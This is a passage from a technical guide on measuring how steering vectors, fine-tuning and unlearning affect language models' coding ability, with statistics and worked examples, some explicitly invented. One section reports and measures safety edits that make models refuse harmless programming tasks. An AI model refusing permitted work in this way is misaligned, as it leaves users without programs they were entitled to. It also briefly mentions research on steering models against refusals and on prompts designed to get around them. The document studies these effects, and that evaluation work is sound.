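| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

The survival rate leaves out cases where no steering was acceptable. With a one-point budget, only 9 of the original 56 cases (16%) ended with a usable vector.

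Raj warns that cautious confidence bounds, as well as real damage, may explain why few settings survived the one-point budget. A calculation supports this. Suppose steering changed 5% of the results, with as many gains as losses. With 1,500 new questions on two of the tests and 1,172 on the third, this harmless setting would stay within a one-point budget on all three only about 13% of the time, even with a one-sided bound. It would nearly always pass with a three-point budget. The 11 settings that failed the capability tests with the three-point budget are therefore better evidence of real harm than the failures with the one-point budget.

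Tests outside the protected set gave worse results. Raj ran the settings chosen under the three-point budget on 64 questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems for which the model writes out its working. Accuracy fell by 10.24 points on average, more than three times the budget. Only 14 of the 56 individual intervals excluded zero, because each question is worth 1.6 points. All 56 cases used the same questions. The models also predicted Wikipedia text less well, with perplexity (higher is worse) rising by 6.63% on average and generally by more at higher relative strengths.

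Some steered models also failed to stop writing. When Raj steered Llama 3.1 away from refusal, 7 of its 24 answers were still unfinished after 4,096 tokens, as were 5 of 24 when he steered it towards hallucination. He left these prompts out of the behaviour scores, which is reasonable when judging tone, but a coding test should count an unfinished program as a failure.

### What the controls rule out

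Adding any large vector disturbs a model, so a change in behaviour doesn't prove that the vector represents the intended concept. Raj compared 109 frozen settings with three kinds of sham vector, using 20 of each kind per setting.

A norm-matched vector points in a random direction but has the same length as the real one. A label-shuffled vector comes from the same examples, but with the two members of each pair swapped with 50% probability, so the differences no longer consistently point towards the behaviour. For the KL-matched control, Raj adjusted the strength of a random vector until it changed the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts about as much as the real vector did, measured by KL divergence.

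The real vectors raised the probability of the desired answer by 12.4 percentage points on average. The average effect of each sham on each model was between −1.1 and 1.4 points. So neither the length of the vector nor a general disturbance of the output explains the change in behaviour.

These results concern the target behaviour, and they don't show what caused the losses on GSM8K. To find the cause, an evaluator would have to run the capability test with the sham vectors too.

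### Steering against prompting

An instruction such as "answer briefly" can serve the same purpose as a steering vector, so steering is worth a loss of coding ability only if it offers something that prompting doesn't. SteerScope, the test suite that Yang and colleagues built for their 23 methods, compares steering with prompting on two Gemma models, with two and nine billion parameters. The goal was to make a model mention a given concept in its answers. A judging model scored how clearly the concept appeared, and the suite averaged the harm over 11 other measures.

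Any activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused more harm on average. A-PSR, which learns when to steer more or less strongly, raised the nine-billion-parameter model's concept score by 1.30 points on a two-point scale. Its average harm was 0.12, equal to losing 12% of the full range of every measure. Vectors made from average differences did much worse. In one comparison on the smaller model, they raised the concept score by 0.31 and lowered fluency by 0.26, also on two-point scales, compared with 0.96 and 0.01 for prompting.

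Layer choice may explain part of that gap. For single-layer methods, Yang and colleagues steered both models at layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the smaller model and 48% of the way through the larger one. In all of Raj's models, the best layer came before the 77% point.

The average also hides differences that matter to programmers. Yang and colleagues recalculated it with a million random sets of weights. When the weights were nearly equal, no other method beat prompting on both counts at once. When a few measures received most of the weight, another method beat it in 11% of the draws for the smaller model and 8% for the larger. Someone who cares mainly about coding would put nearly all the weight on a coding measure, which SteerScope doesn't include. Raj's capability tests don't include code generation either.

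### Direct evidence on code

In the earliest relevant experiment, van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024, *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*) deliberately tried to damage a Llama 2 model's coding ability. They averaged its activations on ordinary text and on code, then added the text average and subtracted the code average. They measured how often the model's most probable next token was correct. At a mild setting, accuracy fell by 10% on code and 3% on text. At a stronger setting, it fell by 40% on code and 20% on text. The same vector can therefore reduce accuracy on code and text by different amounts, and a vector made for another purpose could happen to point partly in this direction. However, next-token accuracy is a poor substitute for running the programs a model writes.

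*Failure by Interference* (2025) reports HumanEval scores before and after steering meant to help models close brackets correctly. The steering multiplied the outputs of 20 attention heads, which gather information from earlier tokens, by a factor between 1.1 and 2.0, rather than adding a vector.

| Model | Original | Steered | Net change in problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 30.48% | 29.87% | −1 |
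| Llama 2 7B | 11.58% | 17.07% | +9 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 10.36% | 10.97% | +1 |

The paper states that steering did not degrade performance, although CodeLlama solved one fewer problem. That difference isn't evidence of harm, but some harm remains possible. If nine of CodeLlama's results changed, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its loss would be 3.6 points. Llama 2's gain would be statistically significant only if at most 17 of its results changed. When up to 60 heads were strengthened, CodeLlama's and Pythia's scores fell by 1% to 1.5%, or about two problems if those figures are percentage points. Closing brackets is itself part of programming, so an improvement here is little evidence of how a vector for honesty or brevity would affect coding.

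*Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) steers models towards writing secure code. The security vector worked best at layers 13 to 15, and pushing the model towards vulnerable code was easier than pushing it towards secure code, so evaluators should test positive and negative coefficients separately. The study also checks whether the programs work, which is essential because a model could score well on security by writing programs that do nothing. But security is part of the intended edit, so these experiments can't show how steering towards an unrelated behaviour affects code.

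None of these experiments measures how many of a model's programs still pass their tests after a vector for a behaviour unrelated to programming is added. Claims that such a vector is safe for code currently rest on results from other tasks.

### Why some studies find little loss

The choice of test probably explains much of the disagreement. The original study of contrastive activation addition, the method Raj uses, found that MMLU scores fell by only a couple of points at coefficients of 1 and −1. An MMLU answer is a single letter, so steering that begins with the answer has little chance to do damage. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) calls MMLU "dose-blind" and relies mainly on GSM8K. Raj's results fit this explanation, since the settings he chose to protect multiple-choice scores did much worse when the model had to write out its working.

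Scoring rules also affect how much ability a model appears to lose. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates the activations within a plane and tests the model every ten degrees around the circle. It reports little loss of benchmark accuracy overall, except in a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, where accuracy dropped between 160° and 280°. When answers didn't match the expected format, strict scoring gave much lower results than lenient scoring, so some of the apparent losses were only changes in format.

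A summary can also sound more favourable than the detailed results. Herbster and colleagues state in their abstract that both selective methods preserved general capabilities better than uniform steering. Later in the paper they make an exception for the method that moves tokens to a target value, which lost capability when they steered Llama towards honesty. The reflection method was more reliable. Anyone choosing between the two methods for a coding assistant would need the result for each model and behaviour.

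### A loss budget for coding

Raj's procedure can protect coding ability if coding problems replace the multiple-choice questions. Suppose a company wants to steer a seven-billion-parameter model towards shorter answers and will accept a loss of at most three points on coding problems. The evaluator randomly splits the 1,682 problems in HumanEval+, MBPP+ and BigCodeBench into a selection set and a confirmation set of 841 each.

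Raj's rule that every benchmark must pass separately would not work well here because half of HumanEval+ is only 82 problems. If steering changed 10% of those results without lowering the score, the lower bound on the change in score would be 5.7 points below zero. The evaluator can instead apply the budget to all 841 problems together. At the same rate of change, a harmless setting would then pass 87% of the time. The evaluator can also report each benchmark separately to show any loss confined to one of them.

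The next step is to test several coefficients at each promising layer, with zero as the baseline. Ong and colleagues first find how strongly they can steer each behaviour before the text degenerates, which gives a sensible upper limit for the coefficients. The table shows invented results for one layer, assuming one greedy answer per problem to keep the arithmetic short.

| Coefficient | Problems lost | Problems gained | Change in score | Lower 95% bound | Within budget |
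|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 | 16 | −0.2 points | −1.4 points | Yes |
| 1.0 | 32 | 26 | −0.7 points | −2.2 points | Yes |
| 1.5 | 53 | 39 | −1.7 points | −3.5 points | No |
| 2.0 | 97 | 54 | −5.1 points | −7.5 points | No |

If the answers keep getting shorter as the coefficient rises, the evaluator chooses a coefficient of 1.0. A coefficient of 1.5 fails because the data are consistent with a loss of more than three points, even though the estimated loss is only 1.7.

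The evaluator then freezes the layer and coefficient and runs the confirmation set. If the steered model fails 37 problems it solved before and solves 26 it failed before, the estimated change is −1.3 points with a lower bound of −2.9, so the setting passes. The evaluator should also check on new prompts that the answers are still shorter. If the setting fails, a second attempt with a coefficient of 0.5 needs new problems, because reusing the confirmation problems would turn them into another selection set.

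Raj chose each layer for its effect on behaviour before he looked at capability. Coding tests run quickly enough for an evaluator to choose the layer and coefficient together. At the program length and speed assumed earlier for a model of this size, one run of the selection set takes less than three minutes. Testing five layers with eight coefficients each would take under two hours, if steering doesn't slow the software down. The more settings an evaluator tries, the more likely it is that the winning setting just had a lucky coding score, so the confirmation set becomes more important.

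A real evaluation should sample several answers per problem, at the temperature users will have. It should also test a prompt that shortens answers as much as the vector does. If the prompt lowers the coding score by one point and the vector lowers it by three, the company has little reason to steer.

The evaluator should also run the frozen setting's sham vectors on the coding problems. The prompts used to set the KL-matched sham's strength should not involve code. Otherwise, the evaluator would choose a sham that disturbs coding about as much as the real vector does, which could hide the difference the test is meant to find.

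Finally, the frozen setting needs to be tested on tasks that weren't used to choose it, such as recent contest problems, problems in a second programming language and longer programs. A coding agent needs its own budget because it may write thousands of tokens over many steps. Herbster and colleagues found that uniform steering made a model repeat itself within and between turns of a conversation, and an agent that keeps issuing the same command could run out of steps before it finishes the task.

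## Finding out why a coding score fell

When an edited model's coding score falls by more than the noise floor, the quickest way to start looking for the cause is to read the failed answers.

### Sorting the failures

The evaluator takes the problems that the original model solved and the edited model failed, and sorts the failed answers into five groups: refusals, answers that reached the token limit, answers in which the harness found no code, code with a syntax error, and programs that ran but gave a wrong result. The check for the token limit has to come before the checks for code and syntax, because an answer cut off at the limit often ends in the middle of a line and could otherwise be recorded as a syntax error.

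It also helps to read the answers marked wrong, because some may be refusals. A model may refuse by writing a function that contains only a polite comment and the word `pass`. Python runs this function without an error, but it fails the tests.

The original model also produces answers that reach the token limit or that the harness handles incorrectly, so every answer from both models should be sorted the same way. The table shows invented results for 1,000 problems, with one greedy answer each. The last two columns show the results after raising the token limit and making the extractor more tolerant.

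| Outcome | Original, first run | Edited, first run | Original, repaired | Edited, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 600 | 500 | 610 | 580 |
| Refused | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Reached the token limit | 14 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| No code found | 8 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Syntax error | 14 | 22 | 14 | 22 |
| Wrong result | 362 | 310 | 374 | 390 |

In the first run, the edited model gave 52 fewer wrong results than the original because 160 of its answers never reached the tests. Half of those would have failed, and after the repairs the edited model gave 16 more wrong results than the original. Sorting the results shows where to look, but the evaluator has to repair the faults and score the answers again to learn how much each one lowered the score.

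### Removing one cause at a time

With only the higher limit, the edited model scores 54.2% and the original 60.6%, a loss of 6.4 points. With only the tolerant extractor, the scores are 53.6% and 60.4%, a loss of 6.8 points. With both, the loss shrinks from 10 points to 3. Two of the edited model's answers passed only with both changes, so its combined gain is slightly larger than the sum of the separate gains.

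The evaluator needs to apply the same repairs to both models on all the problems. Rerunning only the edited model's failures would give it a second attempt that the original didn't get, and some of those failures would pass by luck. A model that solves a problem half the time would pass half of its failures on a second attempt, even with nothing repaired. The extractor is the easiest part to repair fairly, because the evaluator can apply a new one to the saved answers. The new extractor might accept code with or without quotation marks around it, but it should not guess which of several programs the model meant. To raise the token limit, the software can continue each saved answer from where it stopped. Some models repeat the same lines endlessly, and those answers fail at any limit.

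Such repairs can change a score a lot. In *CleanScore* (2026), a 768-token limit and a new answer parser raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on school maths problems from 71% to 93%. Both changes were made at once, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. An edit that makes a model wordier can look especially harmful. Xu and colleagues found that their most effective training method appeared to be the most destructive because 65.3% of the trained model's answers hit the limit.

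An evaluator can estimate the effect of the limit before rerunning anything. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) multiplies the share of answers that reach the limit by the difference in pass rate between finished answers and those that reach it. In the example, 9% of the edited model's answers reached the limit and none passed, while 54.9% of the rest passed, which gives an expected gain of 4.9 points from removing the limit's effect. This assumes the unfinished answers would have passed as often as the others. The estimate is usually too high because long answers tend to come from hard problems. In this case, raising the limit alone gained 4.2 points.

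A third repair is to reword the prompt, for example by asking for one complete function and no explanation. If the new wording raises the original and edited models' scores equally, the test has improved but the loss is still unexplained. If it raises only the edited model's score, the edit has probably changed how the model reads instructions.

Someone who puts the edited model into an existing product with the same limit and extractor as the harness will see the 10-point loss. About 3 points would remain after the developer adjusted the product. This smaller loss is closer to the change in skill, but it doesn't measure skill alone, since it consists of 6 extra refusals, 8 extra syntax errors and 16 extra wrong results. It also needs its own confidence interval. If the repaired comparison has 90 problems lost and 60 gained, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 5.4 points to a loss of 0.6.

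### Drawing many samples

If a real loss remains, the edited model may have lost the ability to solve the problems, or it may still solve them, but less often. Pass@k at a large k helps distinguish these cases. If an edit cuts the solve rate on a problem from 60% to 5%, the gap in pass@1 is 55 points. With 100 samples, the edited model still has a 99.4% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰), so the gap in pass@100 almost disappears. If the edit cuts the solve rate to zero, the gap remains however many samples are drawn.

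If the gap closes with more attempts, that is only weak evidence that the skill survived intact, because extra attempts raise any weak model's score. A smaller model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would also have a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. A useful control is therefore an unedited model with about the same pass@1 as the edited one. If the edited model gains much more from extra samples than this control does, it probably has abilities that it rarely uses. Weak unit tests can also inflate the score, since a hundred attempts give wrong programs more chances to pass.

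The original model needs the same number of fresh samples, and preferably several evaluations, because even if it fails a problem in all 128 samples, its true solve rate could still be as high as 2.3%. Xu and colleagues therefore pooled 11 evaluations of the untrained model, giving 1,408 answers per problem. They then compared the trained model's successes on each problem with this baseline, using an exact test corrected for the number of problems. When they held out each of the 11 evaluations in turn and treated it as a trained model, the test produced no false positives.

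The gap can also grow with k. Xu and colleagues cite 2025 research in which models trained by reinforcement learning had lower pass@k than their original versions when k was large. So an edit can raise pass@1 while reducing the range of problems the model can solve at all.

### Retraining briefly

An evaluator can also look for a hidden skill by training the edited model on a little code. If the skill is still there, the score should recover faster than it would if the model had to learn the skill from scratch. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) suggests that 50 to 100 examples, seen one to three times, are often enough to reverse this kind of loss. The examples must not come from the benchmark, and the evaluator should not use the test problems to make any choices about the retraining.

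The most important control is the original model, retrained in exactly the same way. Retraining on a hundred programs may raise any model's score, for instance by showing it the expected layout. To estimate how quickly a model learns the skill for the first time, the evaluator also needs a model that never had it. Nobody has a copy of a modern language model that is identical except for its coding ability, so an unedited model with the same starting score as the edited one has to stand in. The numbers in this table are invented.

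| Model | Before retraining | After retraining | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 62% | 2 points |
| Edited | 40% | 58% | 18 points |
| Weaker unedited model | 40% | 44% | 4 points |

The edited model gained far more than either control, so most of the missing skill was probably still present. It ends four points behind the retrained original, and this amount of training did not recover those points. If the original had risen to 78% instead, the gap between the two models would still be 20 points, and the edited model's gain would look like new learning.

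Unlearning researchers use similar comparisons. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) calls relearning an established test and cites an experiment in which a once-capable model recovered a skill faster than a model never exposed to it, even though the two had been matched in behaviour. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) gave unlearned models five of the forgotten examples. With two of the unlearning methods, the models recovered sooner than models retrained without the forgotten data. With another, they recovered within four or five passes but scored 0% on the data they were meant to keep, so the evaluator should check other abilities as well as recovery speed.

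Retraining the edited model on text without code is a useful additional test. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that, in a small artificial network, training on unrelated material could bring back erased knowledge, mostly by moving the weights back towards their old values. If a model's Python improved after training on recipes, which contain no code, that would be good evidence that the skill had survived the edit.

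These tests are for edits that change the weights, since an evaluator can simply turn steering off.

### Masked and erased abilities

Early experiments suggested that fine-tuning mostly masks abilities. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small models to count particular letters in a string, then fine-tuned them to count only the letter b. In some of the fine-tuning data, b always appeared exactly once more than a, so a model could get the right answer by counting the a's, as before, and adding one. They call such a small addition to an old ability a wrapper. The fine-tuned models became bad at counting a's, but in those that had been fine-tuned gently, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the ability.

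They also retrained the models to count a's. Where a wrapper had formed, this took about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a control that had never learned to count a's. Retraining took 100 to 1,000 steps when the original training had included plenty of b's.

In a second experiment, Jain and colleagues took models that wrote children's stories, fine-tuned them to avoid plot twists, and then trained them to write twists again. Some of the models never fully stopped writing twists, so the fairest comparison is between the control, which had never learned to write them, and two fine-tuned models that started at the same level, with twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps, the fine-tuned models had reached 44% and 56%, and the control had reached 31%. Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, so each probably comes from only about 16 stories. The training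 loss is stronger evidence, because the control's loss never fell as low as the fine-tuned models' loss did within 300 steps.

*Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) transplanted activations and restored parts of the original weights to find where unlearning had changed the model. It concluded that unlearning by fine-tuning changes how a model retrieves knowledge but does not truly erase the knowledge stored in its weights.

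Later research found that an ability can be masked at first and erased later. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps of training on a new one. A recovery procedure brought it back to nearly 100% when applied at that point, and to 96% when applied at the end of the new task. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) found that repeated unlearning could make scores collapse whether or not the damage was reversible. Relearning restored the models at low learning rates but not at a rate six to ten times higher.

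Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured both stages in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*. They trained small models on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped using the other rules in their own output, but could still interpret them in a prompt for far longer. With a learning rate of η, the time until the behaviour disappeared was proportional to 1/η, and the time until the underlying knowledge decayed to 1/η². Tripling the learning rate therefore makes the behaviour disappear three times sooner and the knowledge decay nine times sooner. Luo and colleagues attribute the decay to random movements of the weights that accumulate during training. Pulling the weights back towards their original values delayed or prevented it.

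They saw the same pattern in a model trained on English and French and then on English alone. It almost stopped writing French within 100 steps. Until about then it could recover its French immediately, but after that it relearned much more slowly. The evidence is weaker for coding models. When Luo and colleagues trained two small Qwen2.5-Coder models to prefer particular styles of indentation and string formatting, the two stages separated only "in limited cases".

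Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, tested for masking without retraining. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on new facts, and its recall of old facts collapsed. They attribute this to the new facts pushing the model's activations in a shared direction, which favours the new answers and hides the old ones. Subtracting the strongest single direction from each weight matrix's update restored most of the old facts, while subtracting a random direction of the same size restored none. An evaluator could try this on a model whose coding score has fallen, with the random direction as the control. The test would be pointless for a rank-one LoRA adapter, because subtracting the strongest direction would remove the whole edit.

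The evidence therefore suggests that short, gentle edits mask skills, while long or aggressive ones do lasting damage. But these experiments tested counting, stories, grammar, facts and formatting, so they don't show how often a lower coding score reflects a masked skill.

### Refusals of harmless programming work

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) explains why safety edits can make a model refuse harmless requests. The model learns to refuse when it sees cues from harmful requests, and some of those cues are harmless in themselves. For example, a model trained to refuse requests for malware might also refuse ordinary web programming requests that contain "inject" or "payload".

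Several sets of harmless requests can measure false refusals. According to *PurpCode* (2025), CyberSecEval's false-refusal test has 750 prompts asking for code that could be mistaken for part of an attack. *PurpCode* also introduces XSCode, a set of 589 shorter requests. An answer passes XSCode only if the model neither refuses nor writes insecure code, so an evaluator has to count refusals and insecure answers separately to explain a lower score. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) covers defensive work, using data from a real cyber-defence competition.

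Ordinary coding tasks can also reveal refusals. *SkillShield* (2026) added security instructions to the prompts of six models, ran the models on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, and counted only refusals on safety grounds. This count doesn't use the benchmark's unit tests, so the many faulty ones don't affect it. Of the 36 combinations of model and instructions, 32 led to at most five refusals. In the worst case, a Qwen3 model refused about 119 tasks (16.3%). With instructions produced by a different method, the same model refused only two. The study changed prompts, but a weight edit could be tested in the same way.

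Results from small samples can be misleading. When Xu and colleagues tested a model on ten prompts, self-training seemed to have made it ten percentage points less likely to refuse harmful requests, but the effect disappeared with 50 prompts. Even if a model refuses none of 100 harmless requests, its true refusal rate for such requests could be as high as 3%.

Leaving out the tasks a model refused can inflate its coding score. Suppose a test has 100 easy and 100 hard security tasks, and the original model solves 80 of the easy ones and 20 of the hard ones, or 50% overall. The edited model has the same skill but refuses 60 of the hard tasks. It solves 80 easy tasks and 8 of the remaining 40 hard ones, so its overall score is 44%. Its score on the tasks it attempted is 63%, which looks like an improvement over the original model's 50%. A fair comparison uses only the 140 tasks that both models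 attempted, and each solves 88 of them. The evaluator should report this comparison alongside the overall score, because users still get no program when the model refuses.

Rewording the refused requests, for example by stating that the user owns the system and wants to repair it, can show whether the skill remains. If the edited model then solves the tasks as often as the original does with the same prompt, the edit changed its willingness to do them and not its skill. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (2026) studies how safety training affects longer security tasks, but notes that comparing its models does not cleanly isolate the cause of their differences. An evaluator who has the exact checkpoint from before the edit can isolate the edit's effect more cleanly by comparing the two versions.

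Edits can also reduce refusals, which may raise a coding score without adding any skill. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) check whether a model steered to stop mistaken refusals keeps its unrelated abilities, still refuses harmful requests, and remains safe against prompts designed to get around its refusals.

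## Finding changes that no chosen test measures

All the tests described so far check for damage in areas the evaluator chose in advance. In April 2026, weeks of such testing at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, missed a side effect on coding.

### A brevity instruction in Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction that engineers added to the system prompt of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, because the new model, Opus 4.7, tended to write too much. (A system prompt is standing text that the model reads before the user's request.) The instruction limited the model to 25 words between tool calls, the steps at which it runs a command or opens a file, and to 100 words in a final answer unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests showed no loss, and Anthropic released the instruction with the model on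 16 April. While investigating complaints, engineers later removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

This change altered a prompt and left the models' weights alone, so it was not a model edit. The lesson still applies to model edits because the weakness was in the testing. Engineers made a change for one purpose and checked it with a fixed set of evaluations that missed the harm. A steering vector for brevity, or fine-tuning on short answers, could cause harm that goes undetected in the same way. A weight edit would also be harder to investigate than a prompt, which engineers can take apart line by line.

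Anthropic doesn't say whether the earlier evaluations covered the wrong tasks or were too small. Their small size alone could explain why they missed the drop. If the drop was three percentage points and a tenth of the problems changed result, a two-sided test would need about 870 problems for an 80% chance of detecting it.

Users had been complaining since early March, before the instruction existed, because two other changes had already made Claude Code worse. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks. On 26 March it released a faulty update that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session left idle for over an hour. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Anthropic had trouble telling the first reports from normal variation in feedback,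 and neither its staff's use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems at first.

Such reports are hard to interpret because a fault that affects only some sessions may barely change the overall complaint rate. Suppose 2% of sessions normally lead to a complaint, and a fault doubles that rate in a tenth of all sessions. The overall rate rises only to 2.2%, and an 80% chance of detecting the rise requires about 81,000 sessions from before the fault and 81,000 from after it. About 1,100 of each would be enough within the affected tenth, but at that stage nobody knows which tenth to look at. Anthropic credits users who sent in specific, reproducible examples with making it possible to find the faults.

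Anthropic has since said that it will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and keep testing the effect of individual lines. It also said that more of its staff will use the exact public version, and that changes that might make the model less capable will run for a soak period before wider release and be rolled out gradually. Even a broader set of evaluations covers only what someone chose to test, so the harder problem is finding a change without knowing where to look.

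### Comparing outputs on a broad pool of prompts

The search that takes the least effort requires a large pool of programming prompts but no unit tests. The pool might contain user requests, unfinished files in 20 languages, error messages to explain and questions about libraries.

The original and edited models can read the same existing programs while the evaluator records the probabilities they give to each next token. This is much faster than having them write new programs, and every position lines up. The average KL divergence over a program of T tokens is

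D = (1/T) Σₜ Σ_w p₀(w | t) ln [p₀(w | t) / p₁(w | t)]

where p₀(w | t) and p₁(w | t) are the probabilities that the original and edited models give to token w at position t. Suppose a loop condition needs `<`. The original model gives `<` a probability of 90% and the mistaken `<=` 10%, while the edited model gives them 60% and 40%. The divergence at that token is

0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.23

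With greedy decoding, both models write `<`, and every test result stays the same. At temperature 1, the edited model makes the mistake four times as often. If both models assign the same probabilities at the program's other 199 tokens, the average divergence is only 0.001, so the evaluator should look at the largest divergences as well as the average.

The evaluator can also have both models write programs for the same problems, run the two programs for each problem on the same inputs, and count how often their outputs differ, which requires no reference solution. If the pool has unit tests, the evaluator can count how many pass/fail results changed between the models. Many results can change even when gains and losses cancel out in the score.

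The frozen control shows how large these counts can be by chance. Suppose the evaluator compares one reference run of the original model with 19 further runs of the original and one run of the edited model. If the edit had no effect, the edited model's run would disagree most with the reference only one time in 20, so flagging the edit whenever this happens gives a false-alarm rate of 5%. The frozen control is less useful for KL divergence, because almost any edit shifts the probabilities a little, and a sensitive test will detect even a small shift. A sham edit is a better comparison for KL divergence. Comparing the divergence across kinds of prompt also helps the evaluator decide where to look, for example if it is concentrated in SQL.

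The choice of pool strongly affects how much damage a comparison finds. In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) edited individual neurons to stop a model from reciting particular passages. They then measured KL divergence on random text, accuracy on general tasks, and damage in other passages where the original model had correctly predicted the same tokens. With at most five neuron updates per passage, the changes on random text were small and task accuracy moved by less than 0.4 points in a seven-billion-parameter model, but the edits damaged 19% of the passages that shared the edited tokens. With up to 20 updates, they damaged 53%.

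The damage could also increase suddenly. Hakimi and colleagues applied 100 requests in a row, with at most five updates each, without restoring the weights. Perplexity on Wikipedia text started at 16.6 and had risen by 1.3 after 50 requests. After 100, the average rise was 53, ranging from 1.5 to 108 depending on the order of the requests. The evaluator should therefore include prompts close to the edit's target and repeat the comparison as edits accumulate.

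These experiments did not involve coding tasks. Liu and colleagues compared completions and showed that a model's code can change a lot while its HumanEval score stays almost the same. Like KL divergence, their comparison couldn't show whether the code got worse. In the example above, the divergence would also be 0.23 if the two tokens were equally good names for a variable.

### Putting the difference into words

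An evaluator can't tell from a large divergence what has changed. Pope and colleagues published a pipeline in May 2026 that uses language models to describe the difference and then checks each description statistically.

The method starts by grouping prompts on similar subjects and collecting answers from the original and edited models. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and writes a hypothesis about how the models differ. Another language model receives the hypothesis and a single answer to a new prompt from the same group. It is not told which model wrote the answer, and it gives a score from 0 to 100 for how well the answer fits the description of one model or the other. If the hypothesis is useful, the two models' answers should get different scores. A Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the scores, checks whether they do.

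Because one run can test more than a hundred hypotheses, the pipeline uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted hypotheses that are false, to 5%. The procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and accepts the first k hypotheses. With the earlier p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20, it accepts three hypotheses, whereas Holm's method accepted two and Bonferroni one. This looser standard suits a search for leads because the evaluator will test each lead again.

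To test whether the pipeline could find a known difference, Pope and colleagues instructed one copy of a Gemini model to adopt one of 36 personas. The pipeline identified the right persona in all four runs for each one, even though the prompts were written for the other personas. They then compared three real pairs of models. One edited model was trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, another had ten facts changed with ROME, and the third had unlearned Harry Potter. The table shows how many hypotheses passed validation, averaged over three runs.

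| Edit | Personality and values (135 hypotheses) | Text about people and groups (50) | Common misconceptions (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Ten ROME edits | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 0 | 10.0 | 0.7 |

The ROME result shows that a fixed test can miss a change. Yes-or-no questions about personality barely detected the edit, but in free text the edited model kept drifting towards the politics of Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union. One of the ten edits concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania. The count of 41 is only a rough measure of the change, because its standard deviation between runs was 12.

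In the unlearning row, the findings depended heavily on the prompts. None of the 135 hypotheses about personality and values passed, which is some evidence that the pipeline doesn't report differences that aren't there. But on prompts about people and groups, the edited model more often left blanks or gave people the wrong roles. Even these hypotheses were weak. Given one answer from each model, the scores put the two in the right order about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

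None of the three prompt sets was about programming, but the pipeline should in principle work with programming requests. At Pope and colleagues' average of nine cents per hypothesis, 200 hypotheses would cost about $18. The model that scores the answers would read the code without running it, so it could miss invalid code, as the judge in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* did. The evaluator could give the scoring model each program's test results and error messages along with the code.

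A validated hypothesis can also contain false details, because it often combines several differences and the test shows only that the whole description helps to tell the models apart. The pipeline uses typical answers, so it may miss a rare fault, such as a mistake that appears only in very long programs.

### Comparing the models' internals

An edit might also change a model's activations in ways that don't show up in a few thousand answers. Kassem and colleagues developed MNEME, a method that uses model diffing to look for these changes.

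It runs the original and edited models on the same 200 million tokens of general text and records their activations at one layer. It then trains a cross-coder, a small network that describes each pair of activations with a shared list of roughly 100,000 features:

z = TopK(E[a₀; a₁]),  â₀ = zD₀,  â₁ = zD₁

Here a₀ and a₁ are the two models' activations, and the encoder E turns them into a list of feature strengths, z. TopK sets all but the strongest to zero, leaving about 100 active features per token. The decoders D₀ and D₁ then rebuild a₀ and a₁ from this same list. Keeping few features active makes each one more likely to stand for something recognisable, such as chemical reactions or legal citations.

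Each feature has one row of numbers in D₀ and another in D₁. If the row's norm is large in D₀ and small in D₁, the edited model uses that feature less than the original does. A large Llama model then describes each feature based on the texts in which that feature was strongest. In the unlearning experiment, MNEME matched these descriptions to MMLU subjects to predict where the edited model's scores had fallen.

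Kassem and colleagues report "up to 95%" accuracy for this experiment, in which they used RMU on three models. But they define accuracy as

(degraded subjects that MNEME flagged) / (all degraded subjects)

False alarms don't affect this number, so it doesn't measure how often a warning from MNEME is wrong. Suppose 20 of MMLU's 57 subjects got worse. A method that flagged 19 of them would score 95% even if it also flagged 30 of the 37 unaffected subjects, and a method that flagged everything would score 100%. Choosing subjects at random scored 47%, so MNEME did better than chance.

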